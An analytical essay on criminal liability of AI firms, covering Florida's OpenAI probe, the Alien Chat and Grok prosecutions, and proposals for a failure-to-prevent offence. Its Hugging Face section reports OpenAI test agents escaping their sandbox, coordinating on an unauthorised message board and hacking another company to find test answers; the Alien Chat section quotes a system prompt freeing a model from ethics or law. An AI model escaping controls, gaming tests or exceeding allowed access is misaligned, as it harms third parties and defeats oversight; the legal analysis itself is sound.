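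According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on cooperating with the police and reporting possible crimes. They asked for these materials from March 2024 to April 17, 2026, with the date of every change. They also demanded charts of OpenAI's senior managers on three dates, the last of which was the day of the shooting, and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT.

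That list would show what OpenAI's rules were and who oversaw them. It doesn't include test results, incident reports or staff emails, which would be better evidence of what anyone knew.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources online and did not encourage anything illegal or harmful (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). She added that the company had volunteered information to the police and was still cooperating.

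Prosecutors later widened the investigation to the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida. The suspect in that case had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbours could hear a gunshot. According to FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026), Uthmeier said on September 8 that investigators were examining what OpenAI's executives knew and intended, and he expected to issue more subpoenas within about a week. By early December 2026, prosecutors had announced no charges against OpenAI or anyone who works there.

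Florida is also suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a civil case filed on June 1. The state alleges that they broke its law on deceptive trade practices by concealing risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The state can win this case without proving a crime, but the criminal prosecutors would also be interested in any suppressed warnings that emerged.

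### Aiding or counselling murder

Under Florida law, a person who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the one who commits it. Uthmeier has relied on this rule from the start, saying that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face murder charges.

Even a person who gave those answers would not necessarily be guilty. A campus guide who tells a stranger when the student union is busiest is not an accomplice to what the stranger does there, because an accomplice has to intend the crime. Someone who had read all of Ikner's questions and then explained how to ready a shotgun would be much more likely to be convicted, because jurors could infer that intent. It would not help him that the information was public.

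ChatGPT isn't a person, and prosecutors cannot simply assign to OpenAI what a human in ChatGPT's place would have understood. Ramsden and Loring (2026) explain in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* that the law looks instead to the human developers. Uthmeier told reporters that there is "nothing new" about convicting corporations, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. He is right, but under respondeat superior the company is guilty through an employee, and nobody has identified an employee who wanted Ikner to succeed.

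To prove this theory, prosecutors would need documents showing that somebody at OpenAI saw what Ikner was planning and meant to help him, or designed ChatGPT to assist violent users. The subpoenaed policies are unlikely to contain such evidence. Even a policy of continuing to serve users whom staff believed to be planning attacks might show indifference rather than intent.

The collective knowledge doctrine would not supply the missing proof. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the two men killed, is suing OpenAI, and her complaint resembles the argument for the doctrine. According to States Newsroom, it alleges that Ikner's conversations "cumulatively" would have shown any thinking human that he was planning to hurt people, and that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots". But the judge in the Boston bank case told jurors to add up what employees knew. Ikner's messages were all in one account,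 and if no employee had read them, there was no employee knowledge to add up. Even if a court counted the stored messages as OpenAI's knowledge, it would have no proof of intent.

Officer liability would not help either, because murder requires a guilty mind.

### Culpable negligence

Legal experts told the news agency AFP that negligence or recklessness would be the most plausible charge, according to The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026). Such offences are often misdemeanours, but manslaughter is a felony in Florida and covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence". This is much more than ordinary carelessness and is usually described as a reckless disregard for human life.

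Prosecutors would have to prove that OpenAI ran ChatGPT in a way that showed this disregard and that doing so caused the deaths, but not that anyone at the company wanted a shooting.

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that a clear-cut case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risk and did not take it seriously enough. Ramsden and Loring point to a civil case in New Mexico, where a jury found Meta liable after hearing that it had received repeated warnings about specific harms to children, kept the design choices behind those harms and misled the public about safety. They think Florida is using its subpoena to look for the same pattern. The equivalent at OpenAI might be tests in which ChatGPT helped to plan an attack, followed by a manager's decision to reject a fix because it would annoy ordinary users.

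Those documents would have to date from before April 17, 2025. A warning OpenAI received later could support a charge over a later death, but it cannot show that anyone disregarded a known risk to the people at Florida State.

Causation may be just as difficult to prove. Ikner made his own decision to attack, and OpenAI would say he could have found the same answers with a search engine. The reply about lunchtimes is especially weak evidence, because any student could guess it. The shotgun instructions were more specific and came at a worse moment, but investigators say Ikner used his stepmother's former service weapon. Prosecutors would have to show which gun the answer concerned and whether the answer affected the attack.

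Collective knowledge would be more useful here than on a charge of aiding murder. Suppose one team at OpenAI knew that ChatGPT missed signs of danger spread over a long conversation, and another knew that some violent users were asking it about weapons. Together, the teams knew of a fairly specific danger that neither saw in full. Florida's courts do not have to follow those of Massachusetts, which refuse to combine employees' knowledge to prove recklessness. Even so, a prosecutor would be asking judges to extend the doctrine in a homicide case, where they are likely to be cautious.

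A better argument would be that the teams should have talked to each other. Their failure to do so might meet an ordinary negligence standard, but it does not easily amount to reckless disregard for human life.

### Charging named employees

Uthmeier has acknowledged that he "can't lock up a company behind bars". He said his office was asking how aware executives were of the crimes and how involved they were (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*).

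Prosecutors would need evidence of each defendant's own conduct and state of mind. The most useful documents would be release approvals, comments on test results, and messages in which someone proposed a safeguard and someone else refused it. For a charge based on Ikner's account, prosecutors would also want the records of any staff member who viewed that account.

A *Park* prosecution would start with the subpoenaed organisation charts, because they show who had the power to change ChatGPT's safeguards. But nobody has identified a regulatory offence by OpenAI, so the charts are mainly useful for finding witnesses, or a single employee whose guilt would make the company guilty too. Prosecutors cannot use the collective knowledge doctrine against individuals, because an executive does not acquire her colleagues' knowledge by working with them.

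It is unclear whether Florida is criminally investigating Altman as well as OpenAI. Meyer (2026) writes in *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* that it is, but the attorney general's announcement names only the company and ChatGPT. Altman is a defendant in the civil suit, but that does not make him a suspect in the criminal investigation.

### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to act

A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people in February 2026. The suspect had also used ChatGPT. According to Meyer, who cites the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI's systems had flagged the account and alarmed staff recommended that the company intervene, but it decided not to and did not alert the police before the attack. Meyer, a former chief technologist at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, argues for liability, and her summary leaves out the company's reasons for not intervening.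 Families of the victims have sued.

If this account is right, the warning in the Tumbler Ridge case went from a monitoring system to staff, and from staff to people who could decide what to do. In the release example, this would be like A taking the test results to D in person. A prosecutor would not need to combine different people's knowledge, and the decision-makers could not say they had never heard about the warning.

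A failure to act is generally not a crime unless there was a legal duty to act, so the question is whether they had one. Ramsden and Loring treat it as unsettled whether AI companies have any legal obligation to detect or report credible threats of violence.

A duty might arise because the company helped to create the danger. The law sometimes requires a person who puts others at risk, even innocently, to take reasonable steps to protect them. This argument would be stronger if ChatGPT gave the attacker practical help than if he only described violent thoughts to it. Meyer says ChatGPT sent the Tumbler Ridge suspect messages about gun violence, but that description could fit either case.

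Canadian law deals with divided responsibility better than American law does. Under Canada's Criminal Code, a court can combine the conduct of several of an organisation's representatives to convict it of an offence of negligence, if the responsible senior officers fell markedly short of reasonable care. But the code says that an omission can be criminal negligence only if the law imposed a duty to act. A Canadian prosecutor could therefore overcome the problem of divided knowledge and still lose a case based on an omission, because the company had no legal duty to act.

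A legislature could create the duty, but it would have to decide which threats to cover. Uthmeier thinks Ikner's questions should at least have prompted an alert to the police. The questions about crowds, prisons and media coverage form an obvious pattern in hindsight, but before the shooting they were a few lines among thousands, and novelists and criminology students ask similar things. A company that reported every such user would overwhelm the police with false alarms and expose many people's private conversations. Ramsden and Loring note that courts have been wary of imposing duties that would require pervasive monitoring.

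A narrower law could require a report only when staff have reviewed an account and concluded that the user poses a credible threat. On the reported facts, such a law might have covered the Tumbler Ridge case, but it would not have covered the Florida State case unless an employee had reviewed Ikner's account. A company could avoid the duty by reviewing fewer accounts, so the law would also need to require a reasonable system of review.

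If such a duty existed, prosecutors would seldom need either doctrine in a case like Tumbler Ridge. The manager who read the recommendation and refused to report would be guilty under the ordinary rules, and so would the company. Officer liability would matter only for more senior executives who controlled the reporting policy but never heard about the account.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. It makes an exception for federal criminal law but not for state criminal law, so OpenAI could raise the defence against Florida prosecutors but not federal ones.

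Section 230 is a doubtful defence for ChatGPT's answers, because Ikner supplied the questions but OpenAI's model wrote the replies. OpenAI could argue that the model only repackaged what other people had published, which fits its statement about public sources. That argument seems weak when the model composes its own sentences and offers to tailor them to a particular gun. The company would have a somewhat better argument if prosecutors accused it of ignoring Ikner's threats, because those were his own words. Even then, prosecutors would be punishing it for failing to warn the police rather than for publishing anything.

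A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have removed Section 230 immunity in civil claims and criminal prosecutions over generative AI, according to the Benton Institute. Its sponsors presented it as a clarification, so the bill does not prove that AI companies have this immunity now.

The free speech defence is more serious. Defending a civil case in Florida, Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, argued that the First Amendment protects listeners whatever the source of the speech. The company quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the amendment is written in terms of "speech," not speakers, according to the National Constitution Center. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage". She did allow the company to assert its users' right to receive that output, according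 to WUFT (2025). Her ruling came early in a civil case, so OpenAI can still argue that its chatbot's output is protected speech. The same dispute has arisen in the Florida State litigation, where Chabba's widow told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Even if ChatGPT's answers are speech, the Constitution does not protect someone who uses words to help commit a crime. In Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, a 1997 civil case, a federal appeal court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help murderers. A free-speech defence is therefore weakest where prosecutors can prove intent, which they probably cannot do against OpenAI. It is considerably stronger against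 a negligence charge, because the state would be punishing a company for carelessly giving out accurate and lawful information.

A charge based on how OpenAI handled warnings would largely avoid this problem, because deciding not to fix a known fault, or not to call the police, is conduct rather than speech. Prosecutors would still have to find a law that required the company to behave differently.

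### The September proposal

On September 8, 2026, Uthmeier proposed a law that would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. Perry reported that nobody had yet drafted the bill. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that his office did not specify what knowledge, intent or involvement prosecutors would have to prove. Legislators will not consider a bill before March 2027 unless the governor or legislative leaders call a special session, according to *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* (2026).

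The proposal would cover companies that own, control or distribute an AI system, including those with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. Uthmeier said it might extend to social media companies that use the technology. The penalties he described were fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and possibly a suspension of the company's business in Florida. All of these fall on companies, and the announcement included no new penalty for executives.

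"Practical control" is the most promising part. Like the *Park* test, it places responsibility on whoever could have prevented the harm. Distribution is a much weaker reason for punishment. A shop that sells subscriptions to somebody else's chatbot cannot change the chatbot's safety settings, and without a defence of powerlessness the shop could be guilty of a crime it could not have prevented.

The lack of a specified state of mind matters even more. If the bill required a company to intend the crime, it would add little to Florida's existing law on aiding and abetting. If it required no state of mind, a company could be guilty whenever its chatbot gave a criminal useful information, despite good testing and reasonable safeguards. Requiring recklessness would be fairer, but prosecutors would then need the internal documents they appear to be looking for now.

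Uthmeier's explanation points towards strict liability. He said that an AI system is not "a silent tool" and that a company whose product "participates in a crime" is not a bystander. A chatbot has no intentions, so the bill would have to define participation by what the chatbot said or did. On a broad definition, the company in the release example would be guilty because its model produced the voices that deceived the victims. The verdict would not depend on what A, B and C knew, or on D's honest belief that the tests had passed. D and E would face no charge unless the legislature added a provision on responsible officers.

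## The Alien Chat convictions in Shanghai and the Grok inquiry in Paris

Florida's prosecutors have not named anyone at OpenAI who wanted ChatGPT to help a gunman. Prosecutors in Shanghai had an easier task because the people who ran the chatbot Alien Chat had written down what they wanted it to do. The Paris inquiry into the social network X and its chatbot, Grok, concerns a much larger company, where responsibility is harder to trace.

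### Alien Chat

Alien Chat was an app that offered young people in China companionship from AI characters. Its makers connected it to a language model from outside China, put it on app stores in June 2023 and charged for membership. Police arrested two people in April 2024 after users reported the app. By then it had more than 116,000 users, 24,000 of them paying, and had collected over 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000), according to *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026).

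In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted both defendants of producing obscene materials for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. Cao describes them as the app's developer and its operator and gives the sentences in that order, which suggests that the developer received the longer one. Their roles may have overlapped, though, since the Beijing News reporter 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, calls them the app's main developers and operators.

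The most important evidence was the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) quotes lines telling the model that "explicit sexual content is allowed" and that it could be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The court treated these lines as proof of intent. It found that the defendants had repeatedly changed the prompt to make sexual conversations run more smoothly, not to improve the app's performance.

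The police examined a random sample of 12,495 chats by 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them, or 29%, as obscene. The obscene chats involved 141 of the 150 users. The defendants had a review system, but it checked only the characters' background stories, not what users and the model wrote to each other.

They had also skipped the security assessment and registration required by China's 2023 rules on generative AI. The defence pointed out that the app was already running when the rules appeared. But the rules had been in force for about eight months when police made the arrests. (The South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) mistakenly puts the arrests first.)

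### Did the instructions cause the obscene text?

The developer whom the press calls by the pseudonym Wang pleaded not guilty. His lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, said Wang had edited the prompt to make the characters more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs. Zhou argued that the foreign models of the time tended to produce sexual replies anyway, and said technical experts supported him. Users also testified that they had actively steered conversations toward sexual content.

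The trial court found that the model would not have kept producing obscene text without the repeated changes to the prompt. On appeal, Zhou asked for AI specialists to testify and for an experiment to test whether the same prompt would necessarily produce obscene text. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court adjourned in January 2026 to consider whether it needed authoritative experts. It heard the case again on May 21 and ruled on December 3. Neither 刘 nor 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) reports whether any expert testified or why the judges rejected the defence.

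Zhou was right to ask for an experiment, but "necessarily" sets the standard too high. A model can answer the same message differently each time. If a prompt raised the share of obscene chats from, say, 2% to 29%, it would have caused most of them without making any one inevitable. A better experiment would run the same model with and without the disputed lines. If the results were the same, the trial court's finding on causation would be wrong.

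Even then, the prompt would count against Wang on intent. One line, quoted by Zhou himself, told the model that explicit sexual content was "expected", which shows what Wang wanted whether or not the model would have produced such content without it. A prosecutor could still argue that Wang had seen what the model produced, profited from it and chosen not to filter it. However, that argument would be about failing to stop obscene text, and Wang was convicted of producing it.

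### Punishing helpers but not users

Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected that the developers had only supplied a tool. He argued that they had at most helped users generate obscene text, and he questioned punishing helpers when nobody had charged the users.

ComplexDiscovery's *When AI Becomes Accomplice* explains that Article 363 of China's Criminal Law punishes people who produce or spread obscene material for profit. The users paid for the chats and did not profit from them. If the users committed no crime, the developers are hard to describe as accomplices. The court avoided this difficulty by treating the developers as producers in their own right.

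The court relied partly on the 2023 rules, under which providers of generative AI bear the responsibilities of content producers. That is a weak basis for a criminal conviction. A regulation can make a company responsible for checking its chatbot's replies without making it the author of every reply. If the rules were enough on their own, any provider whose model wrote something obscene could be guilty. The finding that the defendants had deliberately changed the prompt keeps the judgment within reasonable limits.

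Chinese officials kept changing their minds about the offence, as 刘 recounts:

| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of information networks |
| Police detain Wang | Producing obscene materials for profit |
| Prosecutors approve his arrest | Producing and disseminating; illegal use of networks |
| Police send the case to prosecutors | Producing; illegal use of networks |
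| Prosecutors charge him | Disseminating |
| Trial court convicts | Producing |
| Appeal court gives the final ruling | Producing and disseminating |

The appeal court left both sentences unchanged. It also added dissemination, which is surprising because the trial court had accepted that private chats between a user and a model were not really dissemination. The change may be explained by the app's ranking of popular characters and rewards for their creators, which encouraged users to use one another's characters.

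A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, answered Yan's objection more directly. According to 法治日报's *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), a programmer surnamed Zheng and five others altered a model to write sexual stories and make obscene pictures. They argued that users had picked the characters and typed the requests. The judges replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantive control over the output. All six received prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, though they had taken in only $24,000. None appealed.

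Whether a company controlled what users could obtain is a better test of criminal responsibility than whether it supplied a tool, but the test needs limits. Every AI company has some of this control because it decides what its model will refuse. Zheng's team went further by removing a safeguard in order to sell what it blocked.

### One person with the knowledge and the power

Neither Chinese court needed to combine what different people knew because, unlike in the release example, the same two people built the app, changed its instructions and ran the business. They could not plausibly say that they were unaware of the results because a summary had left them out.

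American prosecutors with similar evidence would not need either special doctrine. They would charge Wang with his own conduct, and a court could attribute his intent to his company through respondeat superior. The Backpage prosecution likewise depended on people who had shaped a service around a crime. An American court would have little trouble deciding who was responsible for the sexual text, but it would have to consider whether such text, written for one adult, is protected speech.

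### How the Paris inquiry reached Grok

The inquiry into X began with its recommendation algorithms, not its chatbot. In January 2025 the Paris prosecutor's office received complaints, including one from the member of parliament Éric Bothorel, that the algorithms were biased. In July prosecutors asked the gendarmerie, one of France's national police forces, to investigate whether X had tampered with its algorithms and extracted data fraudulently.

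Prosecutors extended the inquiry to different offences because of Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI develops. In November 2025 they added posts in French in which Grok had repeated a Holocaust deniers' claim about the gas chambers at Auschwitz. They widened the inquiry again in January 2026, after users had made Grok turn photographs of real people, some of whom appeared to be minors, into sexual images.

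On February 3, 2026, investigators searched X's offices in Paris. The prosecutor's office said the suspected offences included complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of minors, violating people's rights over their own image with sexual deepfakes, denying crimes against humanity, and running an illegal online platform as part of an organised group. It summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on April 20 as the people who had managed X in fact or in law. It also summoned employees as witnesses. These summonses were not charges. X denied wrongdoing and called the search political.

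Yaccarino left X in July 2025, before the posts about Auschwitz and the wave of sexual images. Leading a company during part of an inquiry does not make a person responsible for everything the inquiry covers, and prosecutors could more easily question her about the algorithms than about Grok's later output.

### French rules on companies and managers

Under article 121-2 of the French Penal Code, a company is guilty of an offence that one of its organs or representatives commits on its behalf. An organ is a body or person with legal authority to run the company, such as its board or chief executive. A representative can be someone who has been delegated real authority by such a person. This rule is narrower than respondeat superior, which covers employees of any rank.

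Since about 2012, France's highest criminal court has generally required judges to identify the organ or representative who committed the offence. That leaves little room for combining what different people knew. In the release example, A's finding and D's signature would not make the company guilty of a crime requiring knowledge, because D held the delegated authority and did not know what A had found.

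For managers, French law has something closer to the *Park* doctrine. The head of a business can be guilty when employees break certain regulations, such as those on workplace safety, because he should have made sure that they complied. He can avoid liability by proving that he had delegated the task to someone with the competence, authority and means to do it. John Park, who relied on "dependable subordinates", might therefore have had a stronger defence in France than he had in Baltimore. The French rule is fairer because liability depends on whether the delegation was real, although a company could abuse it by choosing a junior employee to take the blame.

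The offences concerning Grok mostly require more than poor supervision, but complicity is easier to prove under French law than under American law. In France, anyone who knowingly helps prepare or commit an offence is an accomplice. In 2021, in a case about the cement company Lafarge's payments to armed groups in Syria, the same court held that an accomplice to crimes against humanity need not share the criminals' aims. It is enough to know that they are committing or about to commit such crimes and to make the crimes easier to commit. American judges have repeatedly refused to treat a supplier's knowledge as intent, most recently in the case about Cox's internet customers.

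Prosecutors would still have to prove what a manager knew and when, but a public scandal makes that easier. According to the University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?*, users flooded X with sexual deepfakes for weeks. An executive might say he had not foreseen the first images, but after a week of headlines he could hardly deny knowing about them. Keeping the feature running from then on would be his own decision, and prosecutors would not have to combine his knowledge with a tester's.

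The Passau researchers conclude that technology companies can be prosecuted under German law if they tolerate such abuse. A charge based on tolerance would be easier to bring against a large company than a charge based on design, because it requires evidence only of what managers knew and could have done. ComplexDiscovery notes that X promised to block such images in countries where they are illegal, but the restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website. A prosecutor would ask why X, if it could block the images in one place, had not done so earlier and everywhere.

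### Would a large laboratory leave such evidence?

A large laboratory keeps far more records than Alien Chat did. Its engineers log changes to prompts and filters, its testers write reports, and its managers argue by email. Some of these records are likely to survive in the Grok case because the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

Most of those records would be more ambiguous than Alien Chat's prompt. In a large company, C's note on the filter would probably describe a plan to reduce mistaken refusals, and that description might be accurate. The model's behaviour would also depend on training data, test scores and product targets from different teams, none of which had written that the model could ignore the law.

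Large companies sometimes write revealing instructions. In July 2025, after Grok praised Hitler on X, xAI traced the posts partly to instructions telling the chatbot not to be afraid to offend people who were politically correct. Those instructions prove that somebody wanted Grok to be provocative, but not that anybody wanted it to praise Hitler. Similarly, a company's deliberate decision to allow sexual images of adults is not a decision to allow sexual images of children. A prosecutor would have to show that the company knew its safeguards did not distinguish between them.

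Cases that rely on a written design choice will therefore tend to catch small teams that sell something illegal and say so in their own instructions. The six people in Yuyao went to prison over a service with tiny revenues. A laboratory with thousands of employees could do more damage by setting a threshold badly, and the person who set it might have had a respectable reason.

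## The Hugging Face break-in and proposals for an offence of failing to prevent harm

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers during a test. OpenAI was running the agents for its own research, so the deployment decision was to use the models inside the company. No customer had misused a model, and nobody at OpenAI had written instructions like those behind Alien Chat.

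### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It gave them weaker safeguards than its public products have and tried to keep the test computers off the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and, over several days, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained a limited amount of private data and were mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and wrote that the agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed".

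METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

Before the break-in, different OpenAI staff knew different parts of what was happening, much as in the release example. In late May, one team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents crashed a shared system. The security team fixed the faults it knew about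 and testing resumed, but OpenAI admits that the leaders of that response did not know about the message board. By July 8 the agents were back on the internet. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI connected the agents to it.

### Why no existing crime clearly fits

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts would make them read like an indictment containing a confession. His comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it introduces a person who knew what was going on, and prosecutors have no such person in the actual case.

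Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Even the act's provision on recklessly causing damage applies only to someone who intentionally gained access without permission. Leonard Bailey, former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not pursue a charge under the act as it stands. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a ruling that an AI agent cannot break this law, although the person behind it might. British law has a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, asks whether it should be an offence to release a harmful system negligently or recklessly.

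The rules for attributing guilt to companies don't fill the gap. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the looming problem of criminal scienter* points out that under respondeat superior, a company's guilt depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees. Combining employees' knowledge would show that OpenAI knew some of its agents were escaping their controls, but not that it knew about the break-in as it happened, because nobody at OpenAI knew then that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

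Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks this defence works only once. He told Johnson that after a second, third or fourth incident, a company can no longer say it did not know what its agents could do. That is a good argument for recklessness but a weaker one for knowledge in the criminal sense, because a company may know that its agents sometimes escape without being practically certain that the next test will end in a break-in.

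According to Mills (2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*), nobody had filed criminal charges over the incident by October 13, 2026. Some lawyers expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

California filed a civil suit against OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which requires proof that anyone intended a break-in. The state wants an injunction, repayment of losses and penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI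 for Hugging Face and other incidents*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

### Slabe's proposal

Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge who earlier led work on workplace manslaughter laws in Australia, proposed a new corporate offence in Tech Policy Press in August 2026. A prosecutor would have to prove two things:

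1. Conduct by an AI system caused harm above a threshold in the statute. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the system knew or intended anything.
2. The company developed the system and deployed it, either publicly or internally.

The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

Slabe thinks civil claims are not enough, partly because victims may not bring them. Hugging Face depends on the wider AI industry, and it chose to work with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. A conviction would also condemn the conduct publicly and allow a court to restrain a model or put the company on probation.

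His proposal is a failure-to-prevent offence, a kind of offence the United Kingdom already has for bribery, tax evasion and fraud. He took its structure from the newest of these, the fraud offence in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Prosecutors must show that an employee or other person associated with a large organisation committed fraud for its benefit. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud.

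Slabe changes this model more than he acknowledges. Under section 199, a company has to justify its procedures only after the prosecution has proved beyond reasonable doubt that a person connected with it committed a crime. Under his version, the prosecution would have to prove only harm and a link to the company's system, so the company might have to justify its procedures even though nobody did anything wrong. Far more cases would therefore depend on the company's defence.

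His American precedents also support his proposal less than they appear to. He cites *Dotterweich* and *Park* as cases that separate the act from the fault, but under *Park* the prosecution must still prove that the officer had the power to prevent the violation. He also cites TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in 2024 to failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering. That offence, like the one he proposes, punishes a company for a bad compliance programme, but it requires the failure to be wilful.

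### Why he rejects strict liability

Slabe accepts strict liability for civil claims and for regulatory breaches such as missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit, but rejects it for serious crimes. He notes that the U.S. Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to offences with modest penalties. He argues that a conviction would carry less condemnation if a court could impose it on a company ready to prove it had done everything right. He also fears that strict criminal liability would deter useful work, since AI has a much wider range of benefits than, say, transporting nuclear waste, and he thinks a strict liability crime would be hard to pass into law.

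The point about condemnation is the best of these. The point about deterrence is weaker, because Slabe is sympathetic to civil liability without fault, which can be very expensive and would also deter useful work. Medicines are widely useful too, and Congress still made it a strict liability crime to ship adulterated ones.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security executive at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that the owner of a tiger is responsible for what it does if he put no lock on the cage. This argument rests on fault, because the owner should have fitted a lock. Under the civil rule for wild animals, which the legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants to extend to advanced AI, the owner would have to pay for the damage even if the tiger broke a good lock. Slabe's offence would punish an owner who fitted no lock but acquit one who could prove that the lock was good.

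### Making the company prove its innocence

Slabe describes his proposed offence as negligence in substance, with the burden of persuasion shifted to the defendant. American legislatures have some freedom to do this. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a state to make a murder defendant prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance, because the state had not made the absence of that disturbance part of the crime. A statute could likewise define the offence as harm and deployment alone, and make reasonable precautions a separate defence. Defence lawyers would quote Slabe's description to argue that the real accusation is carelessness, which the government should have to prove. They would probably lose, because the Court in *Patterson* focused mainly on how the legislature had defined the crime.

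It is harder to say whether making a company prove it was careful would be fair. Jurors who thought it exactly as likely as not that the company had been careful would have to convict. Slabe argues that the company should bear the burden of proof because it has the evidence. This argument is less convincing in the United States, because a company there has no privilege against self-incrimination and a grand jury can order it to hand over its documents.

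A better argument for his rule would be about missing evidence. When the prosecution must prove carelessness, a company benefits from never having written down why it resumed a test, whereas under his rule the lack of a record would count against it. California's complaint shows why a prosecutor might want such a rule. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

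A reversed burden is tolerable where the only defendant is a company and the usual penalty is a fine, but it would be much harder to defend if a legislature applied it to officers who could go to prison. As a compromise, the legislature could copy *Park* and require the company to produce evidence of its precautions, which the prosecution would then have to disprove.

### What counts as a reasonable precaution

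A criminal statute that uses the word "reasonable" is not automatically too vague. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to criminal antitrust law, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes observed that people's fates often depend on judging a matter of degree the same way a jury later does. Juries in manslaughter cases regularly decide whether a defendant was grossly careless.

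The British government publishes guidance on preventing fraud under six headings: commitment from top management, risk assessment, proportionate procedures, due diligence, communication and monitoring. An AI regulator could use all six, but companies would still need more specific guidance, such as how secure a test environment has to be.

Cases under Britain's older bribery offence have not settled much either, because most have ended in negotiated agreements or guilty pleas. Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment contractor with about 30 employees, was one of the few companies to contest a charge. It argued that such a small firm did not need elaborate anti-bribery procedures. A jury convicted it in 2018, but did not have to explain what procedures would have been enough.

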